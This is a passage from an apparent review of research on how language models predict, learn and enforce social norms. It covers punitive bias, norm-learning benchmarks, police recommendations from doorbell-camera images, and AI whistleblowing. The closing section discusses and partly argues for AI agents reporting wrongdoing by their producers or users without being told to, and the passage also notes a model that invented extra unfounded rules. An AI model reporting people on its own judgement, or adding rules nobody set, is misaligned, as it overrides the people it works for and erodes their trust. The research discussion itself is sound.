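Even the fall in F1 from strong ties to strangers is partly a product of the measure, because F1 tends to be lower when the predicted outcome is rarer. Based on the human answers above, strong ties impose a sanction in at most 78% of cases and strangers in at most 40%. A program that always predicted a sanction would score up to 0.88 for strong ties and up to 0.57 for strangers, without understanding either group. The fall in F1 is therefore weak evidence that models understand strangers less well. The excess of predicted gossip and confrontation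 is better evidence of a punitive bias, because it comes from comparing the models' answers directly with people's.

### From anger to punishment

In the human answers, observers become gradually more likely to impose a sanction as their emotion gets stronger. In several models' answers, the likelihood rises steeply, and a sanction is close to certain once the emotion is moderately strong. The difference is greatest for weak ties and strangers.

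Part of this difference could come from comparing many people with one model. One rater might expect observers to speak up once they are slightly annoyed, and another only when they are furious. Each would have a sharp threshold, but their average would rise gradually. To rule this out, a researcher would have to fit a separate curve for each rater, and three scenarios per person are too few for that.

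In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using a different experimental design. People and four models watched a player divide 30 points between himself and somebody else. Each observer had 10 points and could wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up a set number of them, which varied from 0 to 9. Before deciding, the observer reported how pleasant or unpleasant their emotion was and how intense it was.

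People punished more as the split became less equal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished more often than people. Their punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high for splits up to 20–10. The price had less effect on the models, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

In three of the four models, unpleasant emotion was also more strongly correlated with punishment than it was in people. The correlation was −0.19 for people, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. For GPT-3.5 it was weaker than for people, at −0.10.

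The four models, all now old, were making their own choices rather than predicting people's. A model has no use for points, so it isn't surprising that the number it had to give up didn't affect its choices. The jump at 16–14 is more informative, because it shows that the models treated a trivial inequality much like a serious one.

When Liu and colleagues ran the game without the emotion reports, both people and models punished less, and the drop was larger in three of the models than in people. This raises a problem for NormReact, because its survey also covers observers' emotions. If those questions make models predict more punishment, some of the bias comes from the survey, and a version that covered only actions would show how much.

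### What observers actually do

NormReact compares the models with what people expect others to do, and those expectations can be wrong. Rai and colleagues suggest that their raters may have overestimated punishment. If so, the models exaggerate an error that people already make. Checking this requires evidence of how people actually respond to violations.

Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, studied how people responded to littering at the two largest train stations in Cologne. In each of 404 encounters, an actor dropped litter in front of a passenger who was standing alone, and a colleague nearby recorded the passenger's reaction. The litter was either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish with the same cup inside.

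Only 14.9% of passengers confronted the actor over the cup, and 14.4% over the bag. Yet in surveys at the same stations, people were more bothered by the bag and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. Among those who would be bothered but say nothing, 54% gave fear of retaliation as their reason for the cup and 67% for the bag.

Between these two violations, stronger feelings did not lead to more punishment. A model that predicts near-certain punishment whenever people are moderately angry would do badly on that platform.

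Balafoutas and colleagues also see in this result a rationale for formal institutions, since strangers can't be relied on to punish large violations more than small ones. A traffic camera can catch offenders without anyone risking retaliation, and a legislature can set a higher fine for a more dangerous offence. To predict a fine, a model needs information about the law and the odds of detection, but to predict a stranger's reprimand it needs information about who is nearby and what they could lose by intervening.

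The Cologne figures give no evidence that NormReact's raters overestimated confrontation. The raters chose it 8% of the time in cases involving strangers, about half the rate on the platform. The comparison is loose because the violations and countries differ, and because a passenger alone with a litterer can't leave the reprimand to somebody else.

*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) is a diary study that covers a wider range of relationships. For two weeks, 257 people in the Netherlands reported the violations they came across and what they did about them. Participants gossiped in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%, and they could report more than one response to the same violation.

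People were more likely to confront someone they valued, someone they had power over, or someone who had wronged them personally. When they thought a violation was more serious, they gossiped about and avoided the violator more, but confronted them less. They confronted violators much less often when one stranger had wronged another, which fits what NormReact's raters expected.

Gossip was the most common response in the diaries, but NormReact's raters treated it as only moderately common, perhaps because people don't like to admit how much of it goes on. The models' apparent overestimate of gossip could therefore be partly an error in the human answers. That error is unlikely to explain an overestimate as large as the open models', and the percentages aren't directly comparable, because people notice and write down the violations that bothered them.

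### Fifty-seven countries

NormReact covers one country, and people elsewhere disagree about the right response. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) had 22,863 people rate responses to violations such as singing in a library, sleeping in a restaurant or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants used a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate).

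| Response | Average rating across countries |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 |
| Verbal confrontation | 2.61 |
| Gossip | 2.40 |
| Avoiding the person in future | 2.02 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 |

The last figure comes from a different set of violations. Doing nothing had the highest rating in 31 countries, and verbal confrontation had the highest in the other 26. People in richer countries tended to rate gossip as more appropriate and physical confrontation as less appropriate. But in almost every country, people thought sanctions were more appropriate when they considered the violation worse.

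A model that recommends confrontation when Americans prefer restraint may be giving advice that would suit another country. The bias is still a fault in NormReact, where the raters were American and the characters had common American names, but training a model to match those raters could make it worse elsewhere. For example, telling a visitor to ignore somebody singing in a library would be right by local standards in some countries and wrong in others.

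In countries where people rated a sanction as more appropriate, they also reported using it more, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. But about four fifths of the participants were students, the samples weren't representative, and the violations were minor. Eriksson and colleagues caution that their finding about doing nothing applies only to such violations. People might well respond differently to a more serious one, such as running a red light in front of a school.

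### Where the bias might come from

Rai and colleagues suggest several causes of the punitive bias. Training text may contain more moral outrage than everyday restraint. This seems plausible, since someone who sees a car run a red light and walks on has little reason to post about it. Post-training may also reward decisive answers, and safety policies may push models towards open condemnation.

All six models had gone through post-training, so the study can't separate these explanations. Comparing a pretrained-only model with the assistant built from it on the same scenarios would help. If the pretrained-only model already predicted too much gossip, the pretraining text would be the more likely source. Rai and colleagues also used only one wording for their questions. They expect the results to survive rewording because the answers varied so regularly with the observer's closeness, but wording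 affects moral verdicts enough that this should be tested.

The bias could matter to anyone who asks an assistant how others will react. A woman who asks what her colleagues will think if she leaves a party early may be told that they will talk about her, when most wouldn't notice. Rai and colleagues worry that if many people get such answers, they may believe their communities are more punitive than they are, and conform to rules that few of their neighbours care about. NormReact didn't measure any effect on users, so this remains a conjecture.

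### Sanctioning the bystanders

Bystanders can also face sanctions for doing nothing. For example, a pedestrian might shout at a driver who has run a red light, then ask the others on the pavement why none of them said anything. The second rebuke enforces a metanorm, because it punishes people for failing to punish a violation.

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested whether models recognise how people respond to norm violations in text or images. They used five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and giving up a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six stories. In two, somebody follows the norm and is either praised or not. In three, somebody breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds both the violator and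 the other bystanders who kept quiet.

GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and turned each into a four-panel comic strip. Five models, including GPT-4o, then answered eight questions about every story and every comic, such as what the norm was and whether anybody scolded the violator. They answered 95.33% of the questions correctly for the stories and 83.58% for the comics. Across both formats, median accuracy was 95.8% on stories about violations, 90.6% on stories in which people followed the norm, and 75% on stories in which bystanders were scolded.

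The models did especially badly when asked whether anyone punished people who had not punished a violation. Overall accuracy can hide this failure because the right answer is "yes" in only five of the 30 stories. A program that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time but would miss every case in which a bystander was scolded for not punishing.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of steps. A model has to identify the violation, then the person who punishes it, then the people who should have punished it but didn't. The question is also confusing because it contains two negatives. Testing a plainer version ("Does anybody get told off for staying silent?") would show how much of the difficulty comes from the wording.

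The test measures an easier skill than NormReact does, because the sanction is already in the story and the model only has to notice it. In NormReact, the model has to predict a reaction that hasn't happened. The two lead authors also set the correct answers themselves. Two outsiders checked one norm each and agreed with at least 95.8% of the answers, which is reassuring but covers only two of the five norms. The strongest model tested, GPT-4o, is old, and newer models may find both the comics and the double negative easier.

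### Is it fair to refuse a bad person help?

Withholding help is a less direct sanction than scolding. In half of the Cologne encounters, the actor "accidentally" dropped some books shortly after littering. About 12% of passengers helped her pick them up, compared with 42.9% in an earlier experiment at the same place when she hadn't littered. Whether an observer thinks the passengers who didn't help were rude or that she deserved it may depend on whether the observer saw her litter.

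*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tests which of these views models take. Nearly all of the 21 models condemned refusing to help a person with a good reputation, but they disagreed about refusing to help someone with a bad one. Cooperation researchers distinguish four rules for such cases, and all four treat people with good reputations the same way.

| Rule | Helping a person with a bad reputation | Refusing to help that person | Cooperation in a simulated population |
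|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Stern-Judging | Bad | Good | 96% |

Most models approved of helping people with bad reputations but differed on whether refusing them was acceptable, which puts them between Image Score and Simple Standing. Within most families, the larger and newer models were closer to Simple Standing, which accepts the refusal as justified. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern-Judging, under which people ought to refuse. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. The verdicts also varied with the names of the people involved, and more with the context, such as whether somebody needed money to eat or simply "needs help".

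The last column comes from a simulation of 100 people who repeatedly decide whether to help one another. Each time someone helps, the giver loses one unit and the recipient gains five. Everyone judges everyone else by the same rule, and people tend to copy successful strategies. Under Stern-Judging, people who never help soon get a bad reputation and stop receiving help, while those who refuse them keep their good reputation. Image Score works less well because it gives a person who refuses to help a freeloader the same bad reputation as the freeloader.

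These percentages assume that everyone agrees on who has a bad reputation. When people form their own opinions, the rule used by Llama 3.3 70B leads to almost no cooperation. If Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat, observers who share her opinion approve, but those who think well of Bob now think badly of Ann. The two groups will then disagree about anyone who helps Ann or refuses to. Image Score avoids this because observers need to know only whether Ann helped. A model that never accepts refusal as a punishment may therefore be the safer judge where reputations are uncertain, as they usually are between strangers.

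The simulation also assumes that everyone fully adopts the model's judgement, so it is a poor forecast of how chatbots will affect human cooperation. It is more useful for showing that a small difference in what a model approves of could have large effects if people followed its judgement.

Instructions also changed the models' verdicts. When the prompt set the goal of maximising cooperation, all the models tested this way moved towards Image Score and condemned refusals to help, regardless of who was asking. With shared reputations, Image Score would produce less cooperation than Simple Standing or Stern-Judging.

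Newer models have not clearly continued the move towards accepting refusal. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a three-player game in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor *R* and split equally among all three. A contributor gets back *R*/3 of their own unit, so when *R* is below 3, a player always earns more by keeping the unit.

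By default, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding almost regardless of the other players' reputations, much as Image Score does. Wei and colleagues showed mathematically that stricter rules best sustain cooperation in this game. Under these rules, a player with a good reputation should contribute when both others have good reputations, but may withhold when exactly one of them has a bad reputation. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are "overly forgiving" as judges of reputation.

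The models' reluctance to withhold is easier to defend here than in the two-person case, because withholding also hurts the third player, who has done nothing wrong. Similarly, someone who refused to pay her share of a taxi fare because one of the other two passengers was a cheat would have to justify her refusal to the innocent passenger.

Models expect too much punishment in NormReact but approve of too little here. One habit could produce both results. A model that readily disapproves of anything unkind will expect observers to scold a woman who drops litter, and will also disapprove of the passenger who doesn't help her pick up her books. No study has asked the same model both what punishment it expects and what punishment it approves of in the same case. The Cologne platform would be a good case to use.

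Wei and colleagues then gave the models either a summary of rules that work between two people or an explanation that the aim was to sustain cooperation without rewarding freeloaders. Either one made the models more likely to approve of withholding, especially when both of the other players had bad reputations. When only one player did, the models still approved in fewer than half of the runs. The explanation included the statement that withholding can sometimes be acceptable, so part of the change may come from the models following that hint.

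## Can models learn a norm from its enforcement?

Suppose that in one town, when a light turns green, drivers let the first oncoming car waiting to turn left go ahead of them. No sign mentions this custom. A newcomer who sets off at once gets honked at and has to work out why. She may have broken a local rule, or she may be in the wrong lane or driving without headlights. A model can use the text it was trained on to predict how Americans rate everyday behaviour or how observers react to a familiar violation. That text doesn't cover this town's custom, so the model, like the newcomer, would have to infer it from which drivers get honked at and which don't.

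She can also learn by watching. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats a sanction as information for its target and for everyone who sees it or hears about it.

How much a sanction teaches depends on who imposes it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, had 358 people read about imaginary societies where an authority catches someone in an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing". Participants thought the act more wrong if the authority punished it, but the effect was weaker if they had read that the authority cared little about justice. In the researchers' model, observers assume that the authority chooses a response *r* by weighing

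α₁U₁(*r*) + α₂U₂(*r*) + α₃U₃(*r*),

where the *U* terms are the consequences for the authority, the harm to the target, and how well the punishment fits the wrong. The weights α are the authority's motives. Observers see only *r*, so they have to revise their beliefs about the motives and the wrongness of the act together. The driver who honked might just be impatient. The experiments on language models leave this complication out, because their groups are meant to punish only violations of the norm.

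### A hidden rule in a debate

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues placed a newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, with two background models that debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Both background models are GPT-5-nano, and they know a rule and follow it. The researchers wrote 48 arbitrary rules so that a model couldn't already know them from its training. For example, a message may have to include a check mark, have exactly three paragraphs, or use "drendal" in place of "and".

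One of the rules is that every message must end with the invented word "klomble". With an invented question, a debate might go like this:

1. All three models work out how long a ball takes to fall from a tower. The background models end their answers with "klomble", and the newcomer doesn't.
2. Each background model sends the newcomer "No response." but shares its reasoning with the other background model as usual.
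3. The newcomer tries again. Its instructions tell it to look for constructive ways to restart a discussion if others won't engage, so it may write something friendlier or more detailed. Without "klomble", it gets "No response." again.
4. If its message does end with "klomble", both background models send their reasoning, even if the newcomer's physics is wrong.

Each debate has three rounds, and a run covers 50 questions. The newcomer mostly watches the other two at first and mostly takes part later. The more often newcomers followed the norm, the more of the others' reasoning they saw and the more answers they got right, so a newcomer has good reason to learn the norm.

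The newcomer failed to learn the norms when it had only a record of its last ten debates, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Even Claude Sonnet rarely followed them under the same conditions.

### Four ways to infer the rule

Wynn and colleagues then added a component that can run on a different model and edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. *Normative Modules* (2024) had proposed a similar component that learns which of a community's rule-givers the other members follow. The new study compared four versions.

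| Version | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Conversations between the background models | Makes the newcomer's message consistent with the patterns in them |
| Infer + Edit | The same conversations | States the rule, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | The same conversations, and newcomer messages that got a refusal | Compares the two sets, states the rule, then edits |
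| Theory of Mind | Messages from the background models and the newcomer | Guesses what each background model believes the rule to be, settles on one rule, then edits |

These components helped unevenly. On average, newcomers followed the norm 68.5% of the time when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5-nano. Direct Edit, which never states a rule, had the highest average of the four versions, at 61.4%. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma but only 5.9% with Qwen, probably because a wrong guess about the rule spoils every edit based on it.

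The type of norm also mattered. Newcomers did best when they only had to insert something, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase (60.8%), and much worse when they had to use a word an exact number of times (17.2%). Some of these failures may not be failures to learn, since a model can know that a message must contain "true" exactly twice and still miscount. It is harder to explain why, with Direct Edit, Qwen followed a norm to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time but followed the same kind of norm for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

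The instructions also conflicted with some of the norms. The editing prompt in the Contrastive version specified plain text without special characters, but about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind version had instructions to ignore differences in length, but several norms set a length.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the memory-only newcomer wasn't told that the group had a rule, while three of the four added components had instructions to look for one. Adding a sentence about a hidden rule to the memory-only prompt would show how much of the improvement came from the hint. The newcomer's failure without the hint is still informative, because people who join a group usually suspect that it has unstated rules without being told.

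This evidence bears only indirectly on traffic rules, because the newcomer was a small model and most of the norms concern the format of a text. A check mark doesn't protect anyone, so the newcomer can't work out the rule from its purpose, whereas someone unfamiliar with traffic lights might do so after watching cars cross a junction.

### Copying habits along with the norm

In another experiment, the background models also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol or word. The newcomer could leave these out and still receive the others' reasoning. But the better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it copied the habits. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the component's description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

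This counts against real understanding because a norm is only the part of a group's behaviour that the group expects and enforces. A newcomer that copies everything may be admitted without knowing which behaviour got it admitted. A driver who learned this way would stop at red lights, but she would also check her phone while she waited if the local drivers did. Because she copies everything, she never faces the disapproval that would show her which habits matter. To find out, she would have to drop one habit at a time.

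The copying is weaker evidence in the Direct Edit version, because its instructions ask it to match the patterns in the conversations. It is stronger evidence in the Contrastive and Theory of Mind versions, which can compare accepted messages with the newcomer's own but still copied habits, though somewhat less. However, the Theory of Mind version received the background models' messages without labels showing who wrote them, which made it harder to tell one member's habit from a rule the whole group followed.

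People also copy pointless actions, a tendency psychologists call overimitation. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes a theory that such copying helps children learn conventions and rituals whose purpose isn't apparent. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high levels of overimitation in both adults and children who didn't know they were in an experiment. Copying alone therefore doesn't prove that a learner has no understanding of norms.

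People can be selective about what they copy, however. Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschool children copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying had a downside, and they ran a comparable test on the models. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the background models long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and component, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers infer that the newcomers kept copying these habits and ran out of words. Counting the copied sonnets would give stronger evidence, because the background models' long habits could also make the norm harder to spot.

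### Stronger models in a simulated café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the earlier study, tested more capable models and told them that an unstated social norm might apply. Each model plays a newcomer moving around a grid that represents a café, among at least five scripted agents. The 50 arbitrary norms include leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns and queueing in a zigzag. Nothing prevents a violation, but the violator loses 20 points and everyone sees a red cross beside it. Completing a goal, such as reaching a seat or leaving, earns 10 points.

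After 200 steps, the newcomer's latest guess about the norm becomes final. The newcomer then has to complete two goals in each new episode, where the shortest route breaks the norm. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which it completed both goals without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Where to go | How or when to move | How to queue | How to share space | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
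| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar layouts, such as a bank or a library (51.3%), which suggests it had learned something more general than a route through the café. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and count only the best result from about four people on each. They show that people can learn most of the norms, but an average person would probably score lower.

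The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Li and colleagues see this as a failure to learn from other agents' experience. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, though, because the prompt stated the newcomer's own penalties in words and kept up to five older ones in memory, while another agent's penalty appeared only as a red cross in the image for one step.

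For 56 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol kept the incorrect rule that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. NormGym penalizes every violation, so the first of these moves was enough to refute the rule, but the model dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself.

The same stubbornness might be sensible on a real road. If the police caught 1% of drivers who ran red lights, the chance that 173 such drivers in a row would go uncaught would be 0.99¹⁷³, or about 18%. A newcomer who saw this and concluded that the town had no rule against running red lights could easily be wrong. Norms are much easier to learn in NormGym than in most towns because its penalties are certain and immediate.

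People can learn how a group punishes norm violations by seeing how its members respond. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 Canadians how they would react to various violations. Participants then guessed how 22 strangers would react to different violations, and saw the strangers' answers. The researchers had selected real answers so that most strangers in each group favoured the same punishment, such as gossip. Afterwards, participants chose that punishment more often for the original violations, so they had extended the pattern to violations they had not seen the strangers judge. However, some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the experiment was about.

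NormGym also reports a test in which copying caused fewer problems. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as using the same exit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and still had perfect scores on six of the eight. However, the habits did interfere with the other two, and the test covered only norms that were easy for the model.

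Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the actual norm. In one case, the model correctly described a bent queue but added a required exit route and some areas to avoid. Such caution can improve a model's score, because a ten-step detour in NormGym loses one point and a violation loses 20. The detour is therefore worthwhile if the suspected rule has more than a 5% chance of being real. A model that ends up with many false rules may be weighing these penalties sensibly rather than misunderstanding the norm, though it would be a poor guide for the next newcomer.

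### Backing down in a group chat

Sanctions between people are usually less clear than a red cross. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) ran 6,000 simulated group chats, 1,000 with each of six models. The model joins three or four simulated people who follow a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with a dark joke or answering factual questions in one line. If the model breaks the norm, the others may ignore it, react with an eye-roll emoji, mock it or criticise it directly.

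The main measure is how often a model makes a repair within three turns of a sanction. A repair is an apology, a correction, a change of tone or any other way of backing down. Claude Opus 4.7 made a repair in 84.3% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7% and Mistral Medium 3.1 in 57.6%. Models made repairs less often after mockery (61.4%) than after direct criticism (80.4%), perhaps because they didn't recognise the irony as disapproval.

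This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of chats. Jacniacki and Bilski both work for a company, Humalike. Gemini 3 Flash played the simulated people and also scored the results. The researchers acknowledge that it may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that wouldn't explain why Claude came first.

The scoring is also loose. In one sample chat about a software fault, the norm is to answer briefly, yet the scoring model treats a one-sentence answer from Claude as a violation. A colleague then says she will run some tests, and the scoring model counts this as a sanction by silence. It counts Claude's next message about the fault as a repair, although that message is slightly longer than the supposed violation. A sanction followed in over 99% of the chats with a violation, so there is almost no comparison group to show how often models would have changed their behavior without one.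 Rerunning the same chats with people who don't react would provide that comparison.

Even a genuine repair may reflect agreeableness rather than understanding. Assistants tend to give way to users, as MoralDial's chatbots learned to do from their training conversations, and a model can apologise without knowing which rule it broke. A model that only tends to avoid conflict would apologise more readily to an open critic than to someone making a joke, and Jacniacki and Bilski found this pattern.

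Agreeableness alone would not explain one reported result. The more often Claude and Gemini had seen others follow the norm before their first violation, the less often they broke it afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The four open models showed no clear relationship. But a model whose usual style already fits the norm will tend to break it for the first time late, after many examples, and rarely break it again, even if it has learned nothing. Usual style clearly matters here, since on average the models complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address and 64.3% when it used formal address.

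In a better test, a group member would criticise the model for a message that follows the norm, such as a one-line answer in a chat where everyone writes one-line answers. A model that is only agreeable would apologise and start writing paragraphs, while one that has learned the norm would have a reason to keep its answers short and could point out that everyone else does the same.

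## What happens when a model acts on its judgement?

A model's mistaken verdict about a red light does little harm while it stays in a chat window. It can do more harm if the user calls the police because of it, and still more if the model can contact the police itself. Developers call a model an agent when it can take actions such as sending emails, filling in forms or running programs. An agent can also break norms itself, so researchers can check whether it does things it condemns.

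### A visitor at the door

MoralDial's answer about the taxi driver mentioned the police, but no one was going to act on it. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested advice that a homeowner might follow. Their 928 short videos came from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras and had been shared on a neighbourhood app in 2019. Crowdworkers labelled what the person in each video was doing. About 39% of the videos showed a theft or an actual or attempted break-in. In the rest, someone waited at the door, left or talked to the resident.

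GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet received up to ten still images from each video, with a prompt that described the images as showing an unfamiliar person near someone's home. Each model was asked in one conversation whether a crime was happening and in another whether to call the police. With three runs per video, each model gave 2,784 responses to each question.

| Model and question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
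|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: is a crime happening? | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4: call the police? | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini: is a crime happening? | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini: call the police? | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude: is a crime happening? | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Claude: call the police? | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

None of Gemini's responses stated that a crime was happening, but 46% of them recommended calling the police. Claude's responses recommended this nearly four times as often as they stated that a crime was happening.

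These pairs of answers can be consistent, since a resident can sensibly report a prowler before any crime takes place. Most of Gemini's answers to the first question were also ambiguous, so its recommendations usually accompanied an "it depends" rather than a "no". Jain and colleagues treat that combination as a problem too, because nobody can tell how a model got from uncertain facts to a firm recommendation.

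One of GPT-4's pairs of answers is harder to excuse. Asked the crime question, it described a person standing near the door and reading some papers. Asked the police question about the same video, it described someone lingering suspiciously and going through what looked like another person's mail, and it recommended a call. The crowdworkers had seen a visitor waiting for a resident to respond. GPT-4's description changed with the question, so its stated reason for calling the police can't have come only from what it saw.

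The recommendations also matched the crimes poorly. When the crowdworkers saw no crime, Gemini still recommended calling the police 38.5% of the time and Claude 43%. Based on the published rates, about 49% of Gemini's recommendations and 41% of Claude's were for videos that showed a crime, compared with 39% if the videos had been picked at random.

### The neighbourhood effect

No prompt mentioned the camera's location, but Jain and colleagues knew roughly where it was and looked up census data for the area. They estimated how each factor was related to a "yes" while holding the others constant. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police in areas with a larger share of white residents. Claude showed no clear effect. None of the models recommended the police more often for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. The researchers suspect that developers had worked hard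 on skin-tone bias but had overlooked bias related to the area.

The models' phrasing also differed between neighbourhoods. GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in responses about majority-white neighbourhoods, while Gemini used the phrase "casing the property" more often in responses about other neighbourhoods.

Jain and colleagues report mixed results, although they conclude that models are more likely to recommend police intervention in minority neighbourhoods. For videos that showed a crime, Gemini did the opposite, recommending police intervention in 64.7% of responses for majority-white areas and 51.8% for other areas. For videos without a crime, no model's rate of recommending it differed significantly between the two kinds of area. GPT-4's result is based on only 540 responses because it refused to give the rest, and it refused more often for areas with fewer white residents.

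The measured factors explained 10 to 37% of the variation in recommendations, so the analysis left out much of what a model could see, such as clothing or objects in the picture. Some of these details may differ between neighbourhoods. The study also did not compare the models with people, so Jain and colleagues rely on intuition when they say residents would be unlikely to call the police as readily as Gemini and Claude recommended.

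All three models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The method would work on any current model that accepts images, and it needs only two questions about the same scene.

### From advice to reports

A homeowner can ignore bad advice. If the camera could contact the police without asking her, the rate of false alarms would matter much more, because crimes are rarer at an ordinary front door than on an app where people share videos of them. If 10 of every 1,000 visits involved a crime, a camera with Gemini's rates (about 58% when there was a crime and 38.5% when there wasn't) would report about 6 of the 10 crimes and 381 innocent visitors. Even a system that caught all 10 crimes and raised a false alarm on only 1% of innocent visits would report about 10 innocent visitors.

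Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, nevertheless argue that artificial agents should be able to report some wrongdoing. They use a definition in which a whistleblower has privileged access to an organisation's information and chooses to disclose serious wrongdoing there to an outside body that could put it right. Whistleblowing breaks one norm, the duty to keep a secret, to enforce another. They criticise WhistleBench, an earlier test of language models, for not drawing on the large literature on whistleblowing. WhistleBench counts any attempt by a model to send information outside the conversation without the user's instruction, including an email to the company's own compliance team.

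An agent's position is odder than an employee's because it answers to two parties, a producer and a user. The producer, their term for the organisation that makes or deploys the agent, can inspect and change how it works. The user can only watch what it does and perhaps adjust some settings. The agent may know things about both, and the case for reporting depends heavily on which of them it would report.

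The case is strongest against producers, who know far more about their products than users do. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of website pop-ups that ask for consent to collect personal data. Earlier research found that some sites collect data even when the visitor hasn't consented, despite clear regulation. People can't monitor data processing on that scale, but software that detected a violation could alert the producer, then an auditor if nothing changed, and finally the user and the regulator.

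Producers have reasons to resist such a feature. Building it costs money, and it would weaken their advantage over users. Even an honest company would have good reason to worry about the security risk, since an attacker might exploit the reporting channel to extract confidential information.

Reporting on users is harder to justify. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack, and a smart house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. They favour very strong privacy in the home and want governments to take a position on what home devices may disclose. The two cases differ in how serious the harm is and in how reliably the device can interpret what it picks up, since the people talking to the speaker might be rehearsing a play.

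People would also trust an assistant less if they thought it might report them. The man who drove his bleeding sister through a red light wouldn't ask it whether he had done wrong, so he would never hear that he could have called an ambulance. Most people who raise a possible violation with an assistant want advice, and many of them haven't broken any rule.

It is also unclear whether an agent has the standing to object, as a driver's sister does, though nobody has given that standing to a dashboard assistant. Rai and colleagues found that models tend to overestimate how much bystanders gossip and confront people. This might lead a model to see too many reasons to report someone, but no experiment has tested that link.

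### Who should receive a report?

To prevent what they call "random snitching", Slavkovik and colleagues propose a fixed route for reports, from the organisation's compliance office to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. They also define when a disclosure *e* counts as protected whistleblowing:

WB(*e*) = candidate(*e*) ∧ privileged(*e*) ∧ claim(*e*) ∧ consistent(*e*) ∧ procedure(*e*),

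where ∧ means "and", so a disclosure must meet all five conditions. Suppose a taxi firm uses an agent to manage its records, and the agent notices that somebody deletes camera footage of drivers running red lights before every inspection.

| Condition | What it requires | The taxi firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Discloses a secret about the producer through an authorised reporting channel | Sends the deletion records to the compliance office |
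| Privileged | The agent had special access to the information | The firm gave it access to the footage |
| Claim | Alleges wrongdoing that isn't trivial | Says that someone is destroying evidence |
| Consistent | Makes sense, and no reliable evidence contradicts it | Nothing in the records points to a technical fault |
| Procedure | Starts with the compliance office unless the matter is urgent | Does so |

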